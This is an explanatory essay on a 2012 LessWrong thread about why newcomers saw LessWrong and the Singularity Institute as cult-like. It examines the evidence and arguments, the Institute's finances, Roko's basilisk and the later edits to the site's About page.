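# The 2012 LessWrong discussion of why outsiders saw LessWrong and the Singularity Institute as a cult

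## The 2012 post, its setting and the meaning of "cult"

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, founded in 2009 by the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In March 2012 a member named John Maxwell asked other members why newcomers saw the site and the Singularity Institute, the charity behind it, as a cult. He also asked what members could do about it. The thread drew 247 comments, some of them posted long afterwards.

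Yudkowsky had co-founded the Institute in 2000. Its purpose, according to an early tax filing, was to "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence". RationalWiki, a wiki that criticizes pseudoscience and fringe movements, quotes the filing in its article *LessWrong*. Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a very powerful AI built so that its actions are good for people. The fear was that somebody would build a powerful AI that wasn't friendly, causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

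LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky began writing alongside the economist Robin Hanson in 2006. Over the next few years he wrote the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning that together are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*. By his own account, the Institute grew faster once he began explaining the basics. The Institute hosted LessWrong and used it to recruit staff and raise money. Many early members came from mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to improve the human body and mind through technology, and many were interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. From 2010, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction brought in a different crowd.

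In early 2012, a newcomer to a site about "refining the art of human rationality" could, within a few clicks, be reading about superintelligent machines and freezing people's heads after death.

### Maxwell's post

Maxwell's short post begins with the observation that Google suggested "less wrong cult" and "singularity institute cult" to anyone who typed "less wrong c" or "singularity institute c". He inferred that people must be searching for those phrases fairly often. Nobody seemed to be seriously arguing that LessWrong was a cult, he wrote, "but we do give some newcomers that impression." When a commenter took the post for an attack, Maxwell replied that it was mostly about "how to optimize appearances". He said that whether LessWrong was actually bad was a logically separate question, though members should want to know the truth about it.

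Maxwell asked readers whether the site had seemed cultish to them at first and whether they could suggest easy remedies. He also asked whether the atmosphere might be driving away intelligent people who would otherwise like LessWrong. His last two questions were whether readers knew anyone who had looked at the site and never become an enthusiast, possibly for that reason, and whether the culture would be different if those people had stayed. The last three questions concern who stays on the site as well as how it looks to outsiders. If a forum's manners put off one kind of personality, the people who remain to judge those manners are mostly people who are comfortable with them. Maxwell presumed that some personality types were over-represented among those who had been put off.

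Maxwell took his examples from two pages meant for newcomers. A banner sent every first-time visitor to the About page, which included the sentence "Some people consider the Sequences the most important work they have ever read." He also cited its statement that members would generally vote up a comment that was on-topic, thoughtful and "shows that you're familiar with the Sequences", and a passage recommending the qualities in Yudkowsky's essay *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* in language he found mystical. On the page that introduced the Sequences, he objected to a warning that, without two particular sequences, "little else on Less Wrong will make much sense", which he wrote seemed obviously false to him. Both were wiki pages that members could edit, and Maxwell soon tried to edit them.

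One commenter answered his remark that nobody was arguing the charge seriously by pointing to the people at RationalWiki. Another, who was sick of the subject, paraphrased RationalWiki's view as a charge that LessWrong was a personality cult around Yudkowsky. By 2021 the wiki's *LessWrong* article was milder. Its editors wrote that the site "has been accused of being a personality cult", without naming the accusers, and that the appearance of a cult had since faded. The later wording is weak evidence of what they thought in 2012. A third commenter objected to the word "initially" in Maxwell's first question because they were still getting the impression of a cult.

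Maxwell fell back on a narrower claim, that as far as he knew, no one *fully familiar* with LessWrong was making the accusation. This is harder to refute, but it's also weaker evidence against the accusation, because people who find a place cultish don't usually stay until they are fully familiar with it.

### What the search suggestion is worth

Google says on its current help page that its predictions reflect real searches and also take account of language, location, trending interest and the user's own past searches. If the system worked in roughly the same way in 2012, Maxwell had good reason to think that people were typing those words, though why they typed them is much less clear.

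Some searchers were probably just checking. One commenter explained that people who want to know whether a company is trustworthy can search for its name plus "scam", and are usually reassured to find nothing. But Google records the query and suggests it to other people, who then assume there is something behind it. A second commenter semi-routinely searched for "X cult" when looking into an organisation. When asked whether this ever worked, they said they thought so, based on a very small sample. The problem was already familiar in the search industry. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops & Returns Scam Instant Auto Completions* (2011) covered a report that Google had begun to block "scam" suggestions, but its writer tried a batch of examples and still saw the word in many of them.

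Curiosity then keeps the suggestion going, because people with no suspicions see "less wrong cult" in the list, wonder what it's about and click, which adds another search to the count. Maxwell accepted this point and edited his post to ask readers not to test the suggestion themselves. In a later LessWrong thread on the same problem, one member admitted to having barely resisted clicking. Another reported that typing "Church of Scientology" did not bring up "cult". This was one person's search on one day, but it is a good test of whether the suggestions match a group's reputation, since Scientology is among the groups people most often call a cult. Search engines also suggest "cult" where it doesn't fit. Internet Monitor, a Harvard blog, found that Bing completed "apple is" with "a cult", listed between "losing" and "dead".

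A commenter raised a more innocent possibility. Yudkowsky had written a series of essays on how groups become cultish, and a reader looking for one again would type roughly those words. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* also attributes the suggestion to the amount of discussion of cultishness on the site. One member posted the suggestions they got for "Less Wrong" plus each letter of the alphabet, and the list lends this explanation some support. "Cult" appears under C, next to "cryonics" and "charity", and many of the other entries are titles of LessWrong essays, such as "lost purposes" and "leave a line of retreat". The member was logged in, though, so their own history may have shaped the list.

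These objections don't prove the impression was imaginary, but they do mean we can't tell from the suggestion how common it was, or whether LessWrong provoked it more than other odd internet groups did. A comparison with a dozen forums of similar size would have been more informative.

Testimony in the thread is better evidence that the impression existed. One commenter, who had discovered the site about a week before, had felt it strongly but lost it after reading carefully. But the thread is not a sample of outsiders. Most of those who answered had stayed, as Maxwell had reminded them in the post, and they knew only second-hand about people who hadn't. One member could think of at least four acquaintances who knew of LessWrong or the Institute and were not enthusiasts, "possibly due to atmosphere issues". The thread leaves out anyone who closed the page after two minutes, but its subject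 also attracts people who already have a complaint, so there is bias in both directions. One commenter suggested showing the site to some rational people who had never heard of it and asking what they thought, which would provide evidence that the thread can't.

### Three things people meant by "cult"

Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from people using one word for different things.

In the most serious sense, a cult is a group that controls and harms its members. One commenter used this sense to draft an ideal answer to the question "is LessWrong a cult?" The commenter's answer was that cults are bad because they get people to shun their families, lock up children or kill themselves, whereas LessWrong was "weird, but not harmful", at least for the moment. Published lists of cult signs mostly describe this kind of group. The New England Skeptical Society (2010) reviewed several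 lists and noted that most of the features concern how a group is organised and behaves rather than what it believes.

A second use of the word covers any close group with strange beliefs. One commenter summarized it as "Cult = Clique + Weird Ideas". Another member defended this use as a reasonable shortcut, arguing that people who break one social norm are more likely to break others, so an outsider with five minutes to spare is right to treat weirdness as a sign of danger.

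In the third sense, a group is cultish when its members have stopped criticising their central idea, whether or not the idea is odd or anyone gets hurt. One member used the word this way when they said in the thread that LessWrong was becoming more cultish. They thought the site did too little to keep people out of "happy death spirals", Yudkowsky's term for a loop in which praise for an idea leads to more praise.

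Yudkowsky gave his own view of which sense people really use in *Cultish Countercultishness*, the second of two essays from December 2007 that are now on the website Read the Sequences. The first was *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. He observed that people who nervously ask whether cryonics is a cult would not ask the same about a Republican or Democratic rally, although rallies are full of us-against-them thinking. He inferred that bad reasoning isn't their worry. He also ruled out harm, since cryonicists have no reputation for depriving anyone of sleep. He concluded that these people fear standing alone with an odd opinion, and that "cult" had become a label for whatever seems weird. He added that people asked him the question far more often when he talked about powerful AI than when he talked about probability theory.

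This argument rests on anecdote and comes from a man with an obvious interest in the answer, and there is some evidence against it. In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. reports survey data on how people judge groups. Signs of control, isolation and suppressed information affected their ratings more than unusual predictions or strange practices did, and the clearest single predictor of a "cult" rating was that a group discouraged information from outside. The argument and the survey may be compatible, because people who know something about a group can consider how it treats its members, while someone who has just landed on a web page about the coming machine superintelligence can only judge how strange it seems.

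### Yudkowsky's account: a condition that any group can slide into

Yudkowsky's larger claim is that "is it a cult?" is a badly formed question, because a group can have some features of a cult without the others, so each feature needs its own evidence. Cats and dogs are separate kinds, so an animal with some of a dog's features will reliably have the rest. But the fact that a group divides the world into insiders and outsiders and adores its Favourite Thing doesn't show that its members have stopped thinking, let alone that they will starve a recruit.

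He described cultishness as an attractor, a state towards which a system drifts if nobody pushes back, rather than as a fixed kind of group. He named several group failures that reinforce one another. Members who talk mainly among themselves grow more extreme (group polarisation), and praise encourages more praise. Doubters leave, so the average opinion of those who remain becomes more fervent (he called this evaporative cooling). None of this requires bad people or a bad cause. *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* compares the problem to keeping a house cool in hot weather, which works only while the air conditioner runs. Calling the cause "rationality" no more protects a group than a sign outside reading "Cold!" cools the house.

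Cultishness therefore comes in degrees. For Yudkowsky, the useful question is "How much cultishness and where?" He asked it of science too, where a journal may favour a paper because of a famous name on it, and blind review is one way to counter this. By the same reasoning, strange beliefs and grand goals are only risk factors, and a cultish group may be right about its central idea. If a group deprives people of sleep or threatens dissenters with beatings, that is reason enough not to join, whether or not it is called a cult.

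This account of how groups go wrong is persuasive, and it's more candid than a denial because it implies that LessWrong is somewhat cultish by default. Yudkowsky said he spent a lot of time worrying that the movement around powerful AI would become a cult, and he thought that giving people advice about how to think added to the risk. But the account doesn't much help the newcomers Maxwell was asking about. Yudkowsky advises doubters to examine a group's reasoning and decide for themselves. That takes weeks, and people who already have the impression that LessWrong is a cult are unlikely to spend that long. He also warned readers not to give the explanation in one breath to a nervous friend, who would reply, "Aha, so you're admitting you're a cult!" In the 2012 thread, one exasperated member argued that the essays against cultishness had backfired in this way on a large scale and were the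 source of the "LessWrong is a cult" idea, but Maxwell found this implausible.

### Two commenters, the same checklists, opposite verdicts

*Cultish Countercultishness* describes how arguments about cults usually go. One side declares the group a cult because it fits an item on a list of cult characteristics, and the other declares that it isn't one because it doesn't fit another item. A 2010 exchange on LessWrong, in a thread about existential risk and public relations, came close to this, although both commenters argued more carefully.

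It began when someone suggested that cryonics, transhumanism and the movement around superintelligent AI probably counted as cults in some sense of the word. Another commenter replied that Wikipedia collected seven sets of criteria, from anti-cult activists with every incentive to cast a wide net, and that these movements met none of them. A third disagreed and went through two of the lists for LessWrong itself. One came from Eileen Barker, a British sociologist of religion, and has six signs. The other, from the writer Shirley Harrison, has eight. The commenter concluded that either list "would have us believe" LessWrong was a likely cult. A fourth person went over the same ground and filed it under "probably not a cult". These are the items they fought over:

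| Sign on the list | "Likely cult" | "Probably not a cult" |
|---|---|---|
| Others make members' important decisions (Barker) | Many signed up for cryonics on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson | Most posters have not signed up, and members receive disagreement about it well |
| Sharp us-and-them distinctions, closed to discussion (Barker) | Belief in God is a "common whipping-boy" | Members have discussed it and think it wrong, but nobody treats believers as satanic; the work of the economist Robert Aumann, who is one, ranks high |
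| A leader with a special mission (Harrison) | Yudkowsky thinks himself uniquely qualified for his | He would probably welcome anyone better qualified |
| Revealed doctrine (Harrison) | Members tell critics to "read the Sequences", and think those who still disagree stupid | Nobody has called the Sequences infallible, and intelligent disagreement is welcome |
| Alienation from family and friends (Harrison) | Members feel superior to relatives, and imagine a future without those who refuse cryonics | A wild exaggeration of what the item means |
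| Members' unpaid work enriches the leader (Harrison) | Volunteers help the Institute, which pays Yudkowsky | By that test, anyone who promotes the charity they work for is pushing a cult |

They disagree mostly about how broadly to apply the wording. For example, a set of long essays that everyone tells you to read counts as "revealed doctrine" if the phrase means a text with special standing in the group, but not if it means a text that nobody may question. They hardly disagree about facts. The main exceptions are how LessWrong treated people who argued back and how many members deferred to Yudkowsky on cryonics, and nobody produced a count for either.

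The two commenters' scores were closer than their verdicts. The one who concluded "likely cult" found that about four of Barker's six signs and about five of Harrison's eight applied, and was unsure about one more on each list. The one who concluded "probably not" thought two to four of Barker's signs and two to six of Harrison's might apply, but that only Barker's last, a movement and leader fixed on a single goal, applied strongly. Two people could therefore both count four of Barker's six signs and still disagree about whether the group was a cult, because neither had a rule for how many signs make a cult or how strong each must be.

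The person who doubted the cult charge offered to give $50 to charity if the Institute turned out to pay Yudkowsky far more than similar non-profits paid their researchers. Someone produced the tax filing, which showed that he was paid $88,610 in 2008, compared with a median income of $69,000 in the town where he lived. That comparison didn't settle the bet, which was about researchers' pay at similar non-profits.

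Even the commenter who reached "likely cult" found no deceptive recruitment, misuse of funds or claim to divine authority. The signs this commenter did find have more to do with deference, exclusivity and a consuming goal, which fit the uncritical kind of cultishness more than the harmful kind. You can't see that difference from a single total. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a later Asterisk article by a member of the rationalist community (the wider movement that grew up around LessWrong), calls some groups in the community that had gone badly wrong "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over what counts as a cult.

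## The features that looked like a cult, and members' replies

A member who supported the Institute wrote the most useful list in the thread. It started with a house where core members lived together. The member also wrote that followers had to relearn how to think, down to the basic concepts, and that only those who had done so could understand the group's most important ideas. According to the member, the charity asked for a much larger share of people's income than most charities do, described an extremely good future and an extremely bad one, and claimed to be the group best placed to deal with them. Other people added that the leader wanted to save the world, that members trusted him over the experts in fields where he had no formal training, and that the group had a reputation for unconventional relationships. A second commenter wrote a shorter list of what an outsider might see, including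 that people sometimes call LessWrong a cult.

Many of these features are common in harmless groups. After reading a newspaper article about Keith Raniere, the founder of a group called NXIVM, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky reminded them of Raniere. Rick Ross, a cult expert whom the newspaper interviewed, said that Raniere thought he knew how to reorder human existence, believed he was on the cutting edge of the future, had followers who saw him as a saviour, and used his power to get sex from women. The first two traits would fit Yudkowsky, but also many technology founders. Sexual exploitation is what makes such a group dangerous, and the commenter gave no evidence of it at LessWrong.

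### The founder and the private language

One commenter who still found the site cultish told readers to count how often the other comments mentioned "Eliezer", who seemed to have a single name, "like Prince or Jesus". The commenter thought members cited him as if his having said something were enough, and pointed out that a cultist would also give the obvious answer, that they quote him because he makes sense.

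A better answer was that much of LessWrong disagreed with Yudkowsky about something. The member who made this point thought anyone who agreed with everything Yudkowsky had ever said had probably gone wrong somewhere. In another LessWrong discussion, someone who had spent two weekends at the Institute's house also reported a lot of disagreement, which people there tried to settle by debate and evidence. But the visitor added that people at the house were expected to have read most of the Sequences and to take ideas like Friendly AI seriously. So people could argue with Yudkowsky, though it was perhaps less acceptable to think his whole project was misguided.

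Another member defended LessWrong by saying that it tells people to question everything, even itself. Gwern, a prolific member, replied that this didn't set it apart from every cult, and gave the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand as an example. He added that the Buddha had encouraged criticism too, and that this hadn't prevented Buddhist cults. He was right that a slogan about doubt is weak evidence that a group isn't a cult, and much weaker than members actually disagreeing with the founder in public.

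The newcomer whose impression of a cult had faded after a week still thought it was a problem to have a clear leader whose opinions members treated "like gospel". They saw no easy solution, because they had come to think Yudkowsky's reputation was well earned. A sensible reader would conclude that if his arguments were good, but a convert would too, which makes the newcomer's change of mind weak evidence either way.

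The jargon also looked cultish. One parody of how members talked was "taboo that term or risk becoming mind-killed, which would be un-Bayesian". (Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability given new evidence.) Another commenter had seen the word "litany" in the "Litany of Tarski", a formula that reminds readers to want only true beliefs, and looked it up in a dictionary to confirm that it had a religious meaning. The same person disliked "Bayesian Conspiracy" because there was no conspiracy and there shouldn't be one.

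Defenders said these were jokes. One argued that goofy humour made the Sequences more fun to read, and that more professors lose their students by being boring than by being esoteric. Another thought only someone new to the internet would take the words seriously. A commenter who found the thread later replied that people often joke about uncomfortable truths, which is why it makes sense for airports to detain people who joke about bombs, but conceded that many cults don't allow jokes about themselves. At least one member and their partner cheerfully called the local LessWrong meetup "the cult".

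Every specialist group has jargon, and the religious wording mostly comes from somebody misjudging how it would sound to strangers. It matters more whether the words help people think or let them avoid thinking. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word is to make your point without using it, which makes a claim easier for an outsider to check. Calling someone "mind-killed" is worse, because it lets you dismiss them without answering them. Telling them to "read the Sequences" does the same when the reading takes weeks.

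### Where the money went

The argument about money began when someone suggested adding the large share of revenue spent on staff wages to the list. One member put the 2009 share at about a third. Another, timtyler, thought practically all the revenue went to the staff or their "associates".

They seem to have counted different things. In 2009 the Institute took in $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It paid Yudkowsky $95,550 and its president, Michael Vassar, $52,083. Those salaries come to 34% of the gifts, which is probably where the "third" came from, but only 24% of the gifts and conference income combined. Timtyler's figure covered everyone around the Institute. He acknowledged that some of the money had gone on travel and accommodation, that the Institute had invested some, and that somebody had stolen some. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011),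 a review of the Institute's tax filings, puts the theft at $118,803. That was almost a fifth of the year's gifts and conference income, so "practically all" was too high.

Timtyler was right, though, that people were the main expense. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Institute staff listed four full-time salaries: about $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Vassar, $50,000 for the chief operating officer and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon. A programme for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month, bringing the total to about $400,000 a year.

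Members replied that most research spending goes on salaries. "Do you expect to see an invoice for TDT?" one asked, referring to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice. Another saw three ways for the Institute to avoid looking as if it existed to pay its leaders: pay its researchers little or nothing, hide their pay, or explain why a research charity spends its money on people. He didn't much like any of them, but the third is plainly the honest one. A critic complained that staff wouldn't even consider spending a few hundred dollars on other things, such as outreach. If that is true, it is a reason to question the Institute's priorities, but it falls well short of exploitation.

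Yudkowsky's pay was good for a small charity but not lavish for Silicon Valley. He said his 2009 pay, $95,550, was higher because a payroll company had paid his first month of 2010 in the 2009 tax year. This fits the figures, since removing one month in thirteen leaves $88,200, almost exactly the $88,610 he got in 2008. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. Reinhart wasn't neutral, since he had wanted to support the Institute from the start and ended up deciding to donate, but anyone could check his figures against the filings.

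Timtyler's most damaging claim was that the Institute moved money from its rank and file up to the top, "just like many cults do". The filings did not fit this claim well. Reinhart found that most of the revenue came from a few large donors. In 2007, three of them gave $323,000, including $125,000 from Peter Thiel, a very rich investor and co-founder of PayPal.

The Institute wasn't secretive about its accounts either. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists a tax filing for every year from 2000 to 2022, and Reinhart could already download most of the early ones in 2011. But donors can't judge the quality of research from a tax filing. Reinhart asked how they would verify the value of the core research in the coming years. That is much harder than checking salaries when the research is about a distant danger.

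### Changing what recruits wanted

A member called cousin_it had a more serious worry, that more and more people seemed to think they had a moral duty to sacrifice their lives to help build Friendly AI. Cousin_it wrote that, in Yudkowsky's place, they would have run screaming in the other direction at the sight of the first such person. In cousin_it's view, teaching rationality should help people achieve the goals they already have, and teachers shouldn't take the opportunity to rewrite the goals of someone who is confused, or just young and impressionable.

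Someone objected that people might work on AI risk simply because they want to stay alive. Cousin_it answered with a rough calculation. If the risk is 10% and a lifetime of work lowers it to 9.99%, a selfish person would be giving up all their welfare for a one in ten thousand chance of being saved, which most people wouldn't accept. So such devotion has to come from caring about other people or humanity's future, and a group can make its members care more about these things than they did when they joined.

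Vladimir Nesov, another long-standing member, rejected the choice between serving students' goals and replacing them. He argued that people often act on urges, and that the goals they profess may have little to do with reality. A teacher can correct errors in reasoning without aiming at any particular goal, and the student's goals may change as a result. Cousin_it replied that the teaching should be judged by its results. If LessWrong made many people support Friendly AI but didn't make many more successful in ordinary life, it was probably teaching something other than rationality. Nesov thought that whether the lessons worked was a separate question from what they aimed at.

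Cousin_it was right to look at results rather than intentions, because outsiders can observe only the results. But the test isn't decisive, because a sound argument about AI would also win supporters without helping their careers, and a forum that Yudkowsky founded was always going to attract people who already tended to agree with him.

The best evidence came from Wei Dai, a member who had spent about a week at the Institute's house a few years earlier for a workshop on decision theory. He noticed his values shifting obviously, just from being around more altruistic people and talking with them. The effect mostly wore off after he left. He attributed it to the ordinary human wish for respect and approval, and asked why the Institute should have qualms about it, apart from the bad publicity. Another commenter replied that if cultish changes of values are hard to avoid, this hardly refutes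 the charge that LessWrong is a cult.

This is one man's recollection, and a week in a monastery or a good laboratory might have affected him the same way. He also went home afterward, which gave him some protection that the visiting fellows had less of. GiveWell learned that the Institute gave them room and board and paid some of them $1,500 a month as well. A fellow who began to doubt the mission could therefore lose a home, an income and a circle of friends at once. That isn't abuse, but it makes doubts risky to voice, and it bears on harm far more directly than an odd vocabulary does.

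In another discussion, a member argued that cults make people cut their ties with friends and family, and that LessWrong had never done anything like that. Someone replied that the ties only need to weaken until people take their sense of what is normal from the small group.

Some comments suggested that involvement in the community had hurt members or required sacrifices. One commenter had given up very important relationships to move to California. Another had written a post urging people to take ideas seriously, but now took it back because he thought the advice had clearly damaged two members, whom he named. A sceptic in the thread wondered whether the talk of sacrifice was empty. These remarks are evidence that it wasn't, but they are too scattered to show how common such sacrifices or harm were.

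Reinhart gave the strongest testimony that the Institute was not a cult. After reading its tax filings, he attended its minicamp, a short course in rationality, partly to find out whether it was one. He came away 95% confident that it wasn't. He said the people he met were curious and critical, and that nobody was blindly following orders. He thought stepping into a church was several orders of magnitude more dangerous psychologically. He left a 5% chance that the Institute had duped him, that he had been too far from any inner circle to see it, or that he didn't know what to look for.

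Reinhart looked at how the group treats people and found nothing wrong, but a short visit can't show what happens to those who stay for years. His account also doesn't contradict Wei Dai's, since a person's values can shift without anybody giving an order.

### Confidence without outside tests

Aaron Swartz, the programmer and campaigner for free access to information, joined the thread some time after it began. He posted as aaronsw, also the address of his website, and members remembered his LessWrong posts in the forum's memorial thread, *Farewell Aaron Swartz (1986-2013)*. His comments refer to Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Institute, which appeared in May 2012, so he wrote them between then and his death in January 2013.

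Swartz thought the biggest reason LessWrong seemed like a cult was that its members were remarkably sure of their unusual views and hardly tried to test them against anything outside. When Maxwell asked for a specific example, Swartz chose Yudkowsky's views on quantum mechanics.

Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics obviously true. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states, but anyone who measures it sees only one. In the traditional account, measurement makes the combination collapse into a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, there is no collapse. Every result occurs in its own branch of reality, and the observer in each branch sees only that result. Swartz asked how rational it was to believe you had proved most physicists wrong without showing the proof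 to any physicists.

Members replied in part that Yudkowsky's argument for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics isn't eccentric. One member explained that a theory without collapse accounts for the same observations with one fewer assumption, and that other things being equal we should prefer the simpler theory. Yudkowsky said that plenty of physicists had read his essays when they came out, "the most famous name being Scott Aaronson", though someone pointed out that Aaronson is a computer scientist. Yudkowsky also said that he was only explaining other people's work, and that by some polls a majority of theoretical physicists already believed in many worlds.

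A member then traced one such poll, with a figure of 58%, to Frank Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality*, which cites it in a note as "Raub 1991 (unpublished)". Tipler named Murray Gell-Mann and Steven Weinberg among the believers, but the member noted that Gell-Mann's latest paper described a single history and Weinberg's was about collapse. Another member reported that David Deutsch, a leading defender of many worlds, had put support among specialists in the foundations of quantum theory below 10%. That figure is second-hand too, but the 58% poll was unpublished and two decades old, so it could not show what physicists thought in 2012.

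A commenter pointed out that you can believe many worlds is basically right without thinking that no other interpretation is worth considering, and suspected that the stronger view was very uncommon outside LessWrong. Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that a physicist who understood probability theory well enough should see that the single-world alternatives don't work, but that such physicists were rare. So whatever the polls showed, he did think he could see something that most physicists had missed, as Swartz had said.

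None of this shows that Yudkowsky was wrong about physics, and being too sure about quantum mechanics harms nobody. It matters because LessWrong asked people to trust the same habits of reasoning on questions where a mistake would do them more harm. On the other hand, members had just publicly criticized their founder's claim in detail, including the footnote, which is not how a personality cult behaves. Swartz was not a hostile outsider. When Maxwell accused him of dismissing LessWrong, he replied that this was a bizarre thing to say given how much time he had been spending there. This counts against Maxwell's fallback claim that no one fully familiar with the site was making the accusation, although Swartz said only that it *seemed* like a cult.

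Another commenter made the related complaint that outsiders can test the graduates of a maths course, but it's much harder to check whether someone has become more rational. One member suggested PredictionBook, a site where people record forecasts with probabilities and later see how often they were right. LessWrong members and outsiders could make the same predictions, and anyone could compare the scores. Gwern already used the site and believed his record showed real skill. This is a good test and close to what Swartz was asking for. However, skill at forecasting events in the next year or two would be only modest evidence of good judgement about machines that don't exist yet.

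### The forbidden idea

In 2010 a member called Roko argued on LessWrong that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and for several years banned discussion of the idea, which became known as Roko's basilisk.

This looks worse to an outsider than anything else here, because a leader forbade a topic on the grounds that thinking about it was dangerous. A member who had been on the site for a couple of months thought people took such dangers far too seriously, but added that sane critical comments on the relevant posts always got plenty of upvotes. Another member, writing in 2010, had considered the affair confusing rather than outrageous, and wondered whether that had been too generous.

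The ban covered one idea on one website, and members could read about it elsewhere, so it gave the site far less control than harmful groups have over what their members hear. It also failed to suppress the idea, since "basilisk" was among the search suggestions that a member listed in the 2012 thread. But the ban was bad for the site's reasoning, because readers frightened by the argument couldn't ask on LessWrong whether it was sound, and the people best able to explain its flaws couldn't do so there.

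## What members proposed to change, and what happened

Members disagreed about whether to discuss the cult impression at all. Grognor blamed Yudkowsky's essays against cultishness for spreading the idea. He thought that "even bringing it up is actively harmful" and told Maxwell to stop. Viliam_Bur argued that a long explanation of why you aren't a cult is just what a cult would write, and that people who skim it will remember only the keywords. He recommended giving a short reply, such as asking what evil thing LessWrong had done besides downvoting somebody's forum post, and then changing the subject. He also wanted more practical advice on the front page, because he thought people who discuss diets don't look like a doomsday cult. Someone replied that they couldn't easily think of a cult that took no interest in its members' diets.

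Others thought silence would look worse. One member wrote that a lack of self-criticism is one reason people call communities cults. Another commenter said Maxwell's post had somewhat improved their opinion of LessWrong, but some of the replies had lowered it below where it started. This was only one reader's reaction, but neither Grognor nor Viliam_Bur offered any evidence that raising the subject put people off.

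The site's FAQ already answered the question "Am I joining a cult?" The answer was that members didn't pretend to be open-minded about long-settled issues just to avoid offending people. This explains why members agree so much, but a nervous newcomer probably wants to know how they treat people who disagree.

### What people suggested

Many suggestions were about appearance. Besides Maxwell's plan to reword the pages for newcomers, one member wanted a video in which two likeable people explained what LessWrong was. Another, Antisuji, thought the Institute should consider hiring a communications professional, and doubted that any regular reader of the site could do the job. A third, wedrifid, pointed out that this would be a big expense for such a small charity. Someone else suspected that the people the Institute most needed would find professional marketing more off-putting than "science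 fiction-flavored weirdness". Antisuji then suggested a one-off redesign of the front page instead.

These changes might have brought in more readers, but they wouldn't have fixed anything that critics thought was wrong with the group. Clearer writing might have fixed some of it. One member passed on a friend's complaint that LessWrong writers used terms without explaining them and preached to the converted. The friend's model for better writing was an episode of the radio programme *This American Life* that explained the financial crisis in an hour. Explaining the jargon would make the site look less like a sect and let strangers follow the arguments well enough to find mistakes in them.

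The main structural proposal was to separate AI from rationality. The newcomer who had found the site a week earlier suggested moving the articles on AI and the singularity elsewhere and removing the links to the Institute from the navigation bar. Another member objected that the weird ideas were integral to LessWrong and that disguising them would be counterproductive. I think the objection is right if the same people would still have used the rationality site to recruit for the AI charity. A separation with different staff and money would have done more, because it would have partly answered cousin_it's worry that the teachers were changing their students' goals to suit their own organisation.

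Other suggestions concerned how members behaved. The member daenerys thought the cult impression wore off, but after four months she still found the forum's harshness difficult. She also thought a nicer LessWrong would be less comfortable for many existing members. Another member knew a maths graduate student who had disliked the site but responded well to a LessWrong-style seminar because it was more "compassionate".

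The most useful proposal came from William_Quixote, who suggested testing whether the teaching worked by having members make a set number of bets or predictions each month, to see whether they did better than the general population and whether they improved. Comparing members with the population would be hard to interpret, because LessWrong may attract people who are already good at forecasting. Improvement over time would be better evidence if members were compared with outsiders who practised just as much. William_Quixote tried PredictionBook, the forecasting site Gwern had recommended, for a month and a half, but nobody in the thread reported running the group comparison.

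### The fight over the About page

Maxwell had expected an easy fix, but Grognor reversed his edits to the About page. The two couldn't agree on how to introduce the *Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, which the page reproduced at length. Vladimir Nesov disliked both Maxwell's new wording and the existing line, which he had written himself to improve on an earlier one.

Wedrifid, who had to ask who Grognor was, told Maxwell that Grognor's opinion wouldn't matter much if Maxwell got public support for a wording. He suggested that Maxwell "delete the sentence entirely", since he had never really liked the virtues page. Maxwell thought this was a great idea, and another member agreed. But when Maxwell treated the matter as settled, Nesov reversed the change. Nesov pointed out that wedrifid's remark had only two upvotes, and that the voters couldn't have been sure what wedrifid meant. He wanted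 a separate post with a clearer vote. Maxwell replied "Okay", but he sounded frustrated in an answer to wedrifid, who had said that a partial improvement was sometimes worth delaying because it could weaken the pressure for a full one. Maxwell told him that he had little energy left for the dispute, and that he wouldn't rethink the whole page if he had to fight "tooth and nail for every sentence".

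The argument continued on the wiki's talk page, which survives in LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]*. On 16 March Grognor asked Maxwell to stop describing him as "some kind of malevolent force", and Maxwell removed most of the references to him. Two days later a member called Matt wrote that the virtues were awesome, but too weird and too long for an About page. He persuaded another editor, Paper-machine, who had been complaining about how Maxwell counted his supporters. Nesov said he was merely ambivalent about removing the section. Maxwell conceded that he had declared the dispute over too soon.

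He eventually got most of the changes he wanted. A series of undated edits preserved by LessWrong replaced the claim that some people consider the Sequences the most important work they have ever read with "highly recommended". The line about the virtues had described them as something "many of us believe in". It was changed to a neutral statement that the essay described some important aspects of rationality, and the whole section was later removed. Someone also cut the word "latest" from the claim to use "the latest insights" of several sciences, which a commenter in Maxwell's thread had said wasn't true.

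In August Maxwell tried again, with *Proposed rewrites of LW home page, about page, and FAQ* (2012). This time he wrote complete alternatives and set up polls so members could choose which text to work from. He had seen people elsewhere online describe LessWrong in ways he thought were untrue, and their descriptions seemed to come mostly from these pages. He thought the About page should mainly describe and link to good posts, so visitors could judge the site by reading it.

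The version in LessWrong's *Old Less Wrong About Page* follows this plan closely. It leaves out the virtues and the sentence about the most important work, but it lists transhumanism, cryonics and caution about AI research as odd ideas that users have been known to hold. So the page became less reverent without hiding the site's strange ideas. I think that was the right choice, since newcomers would soon have come across them anyway.

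Maxwell was still looking after the page in November 2015. LessWrong's edit log shows that he changed "a large, active website" to "an online community" and added the note "Not so active anymore unfortunately". A member called Elo completely rewrote the page in February 2017.

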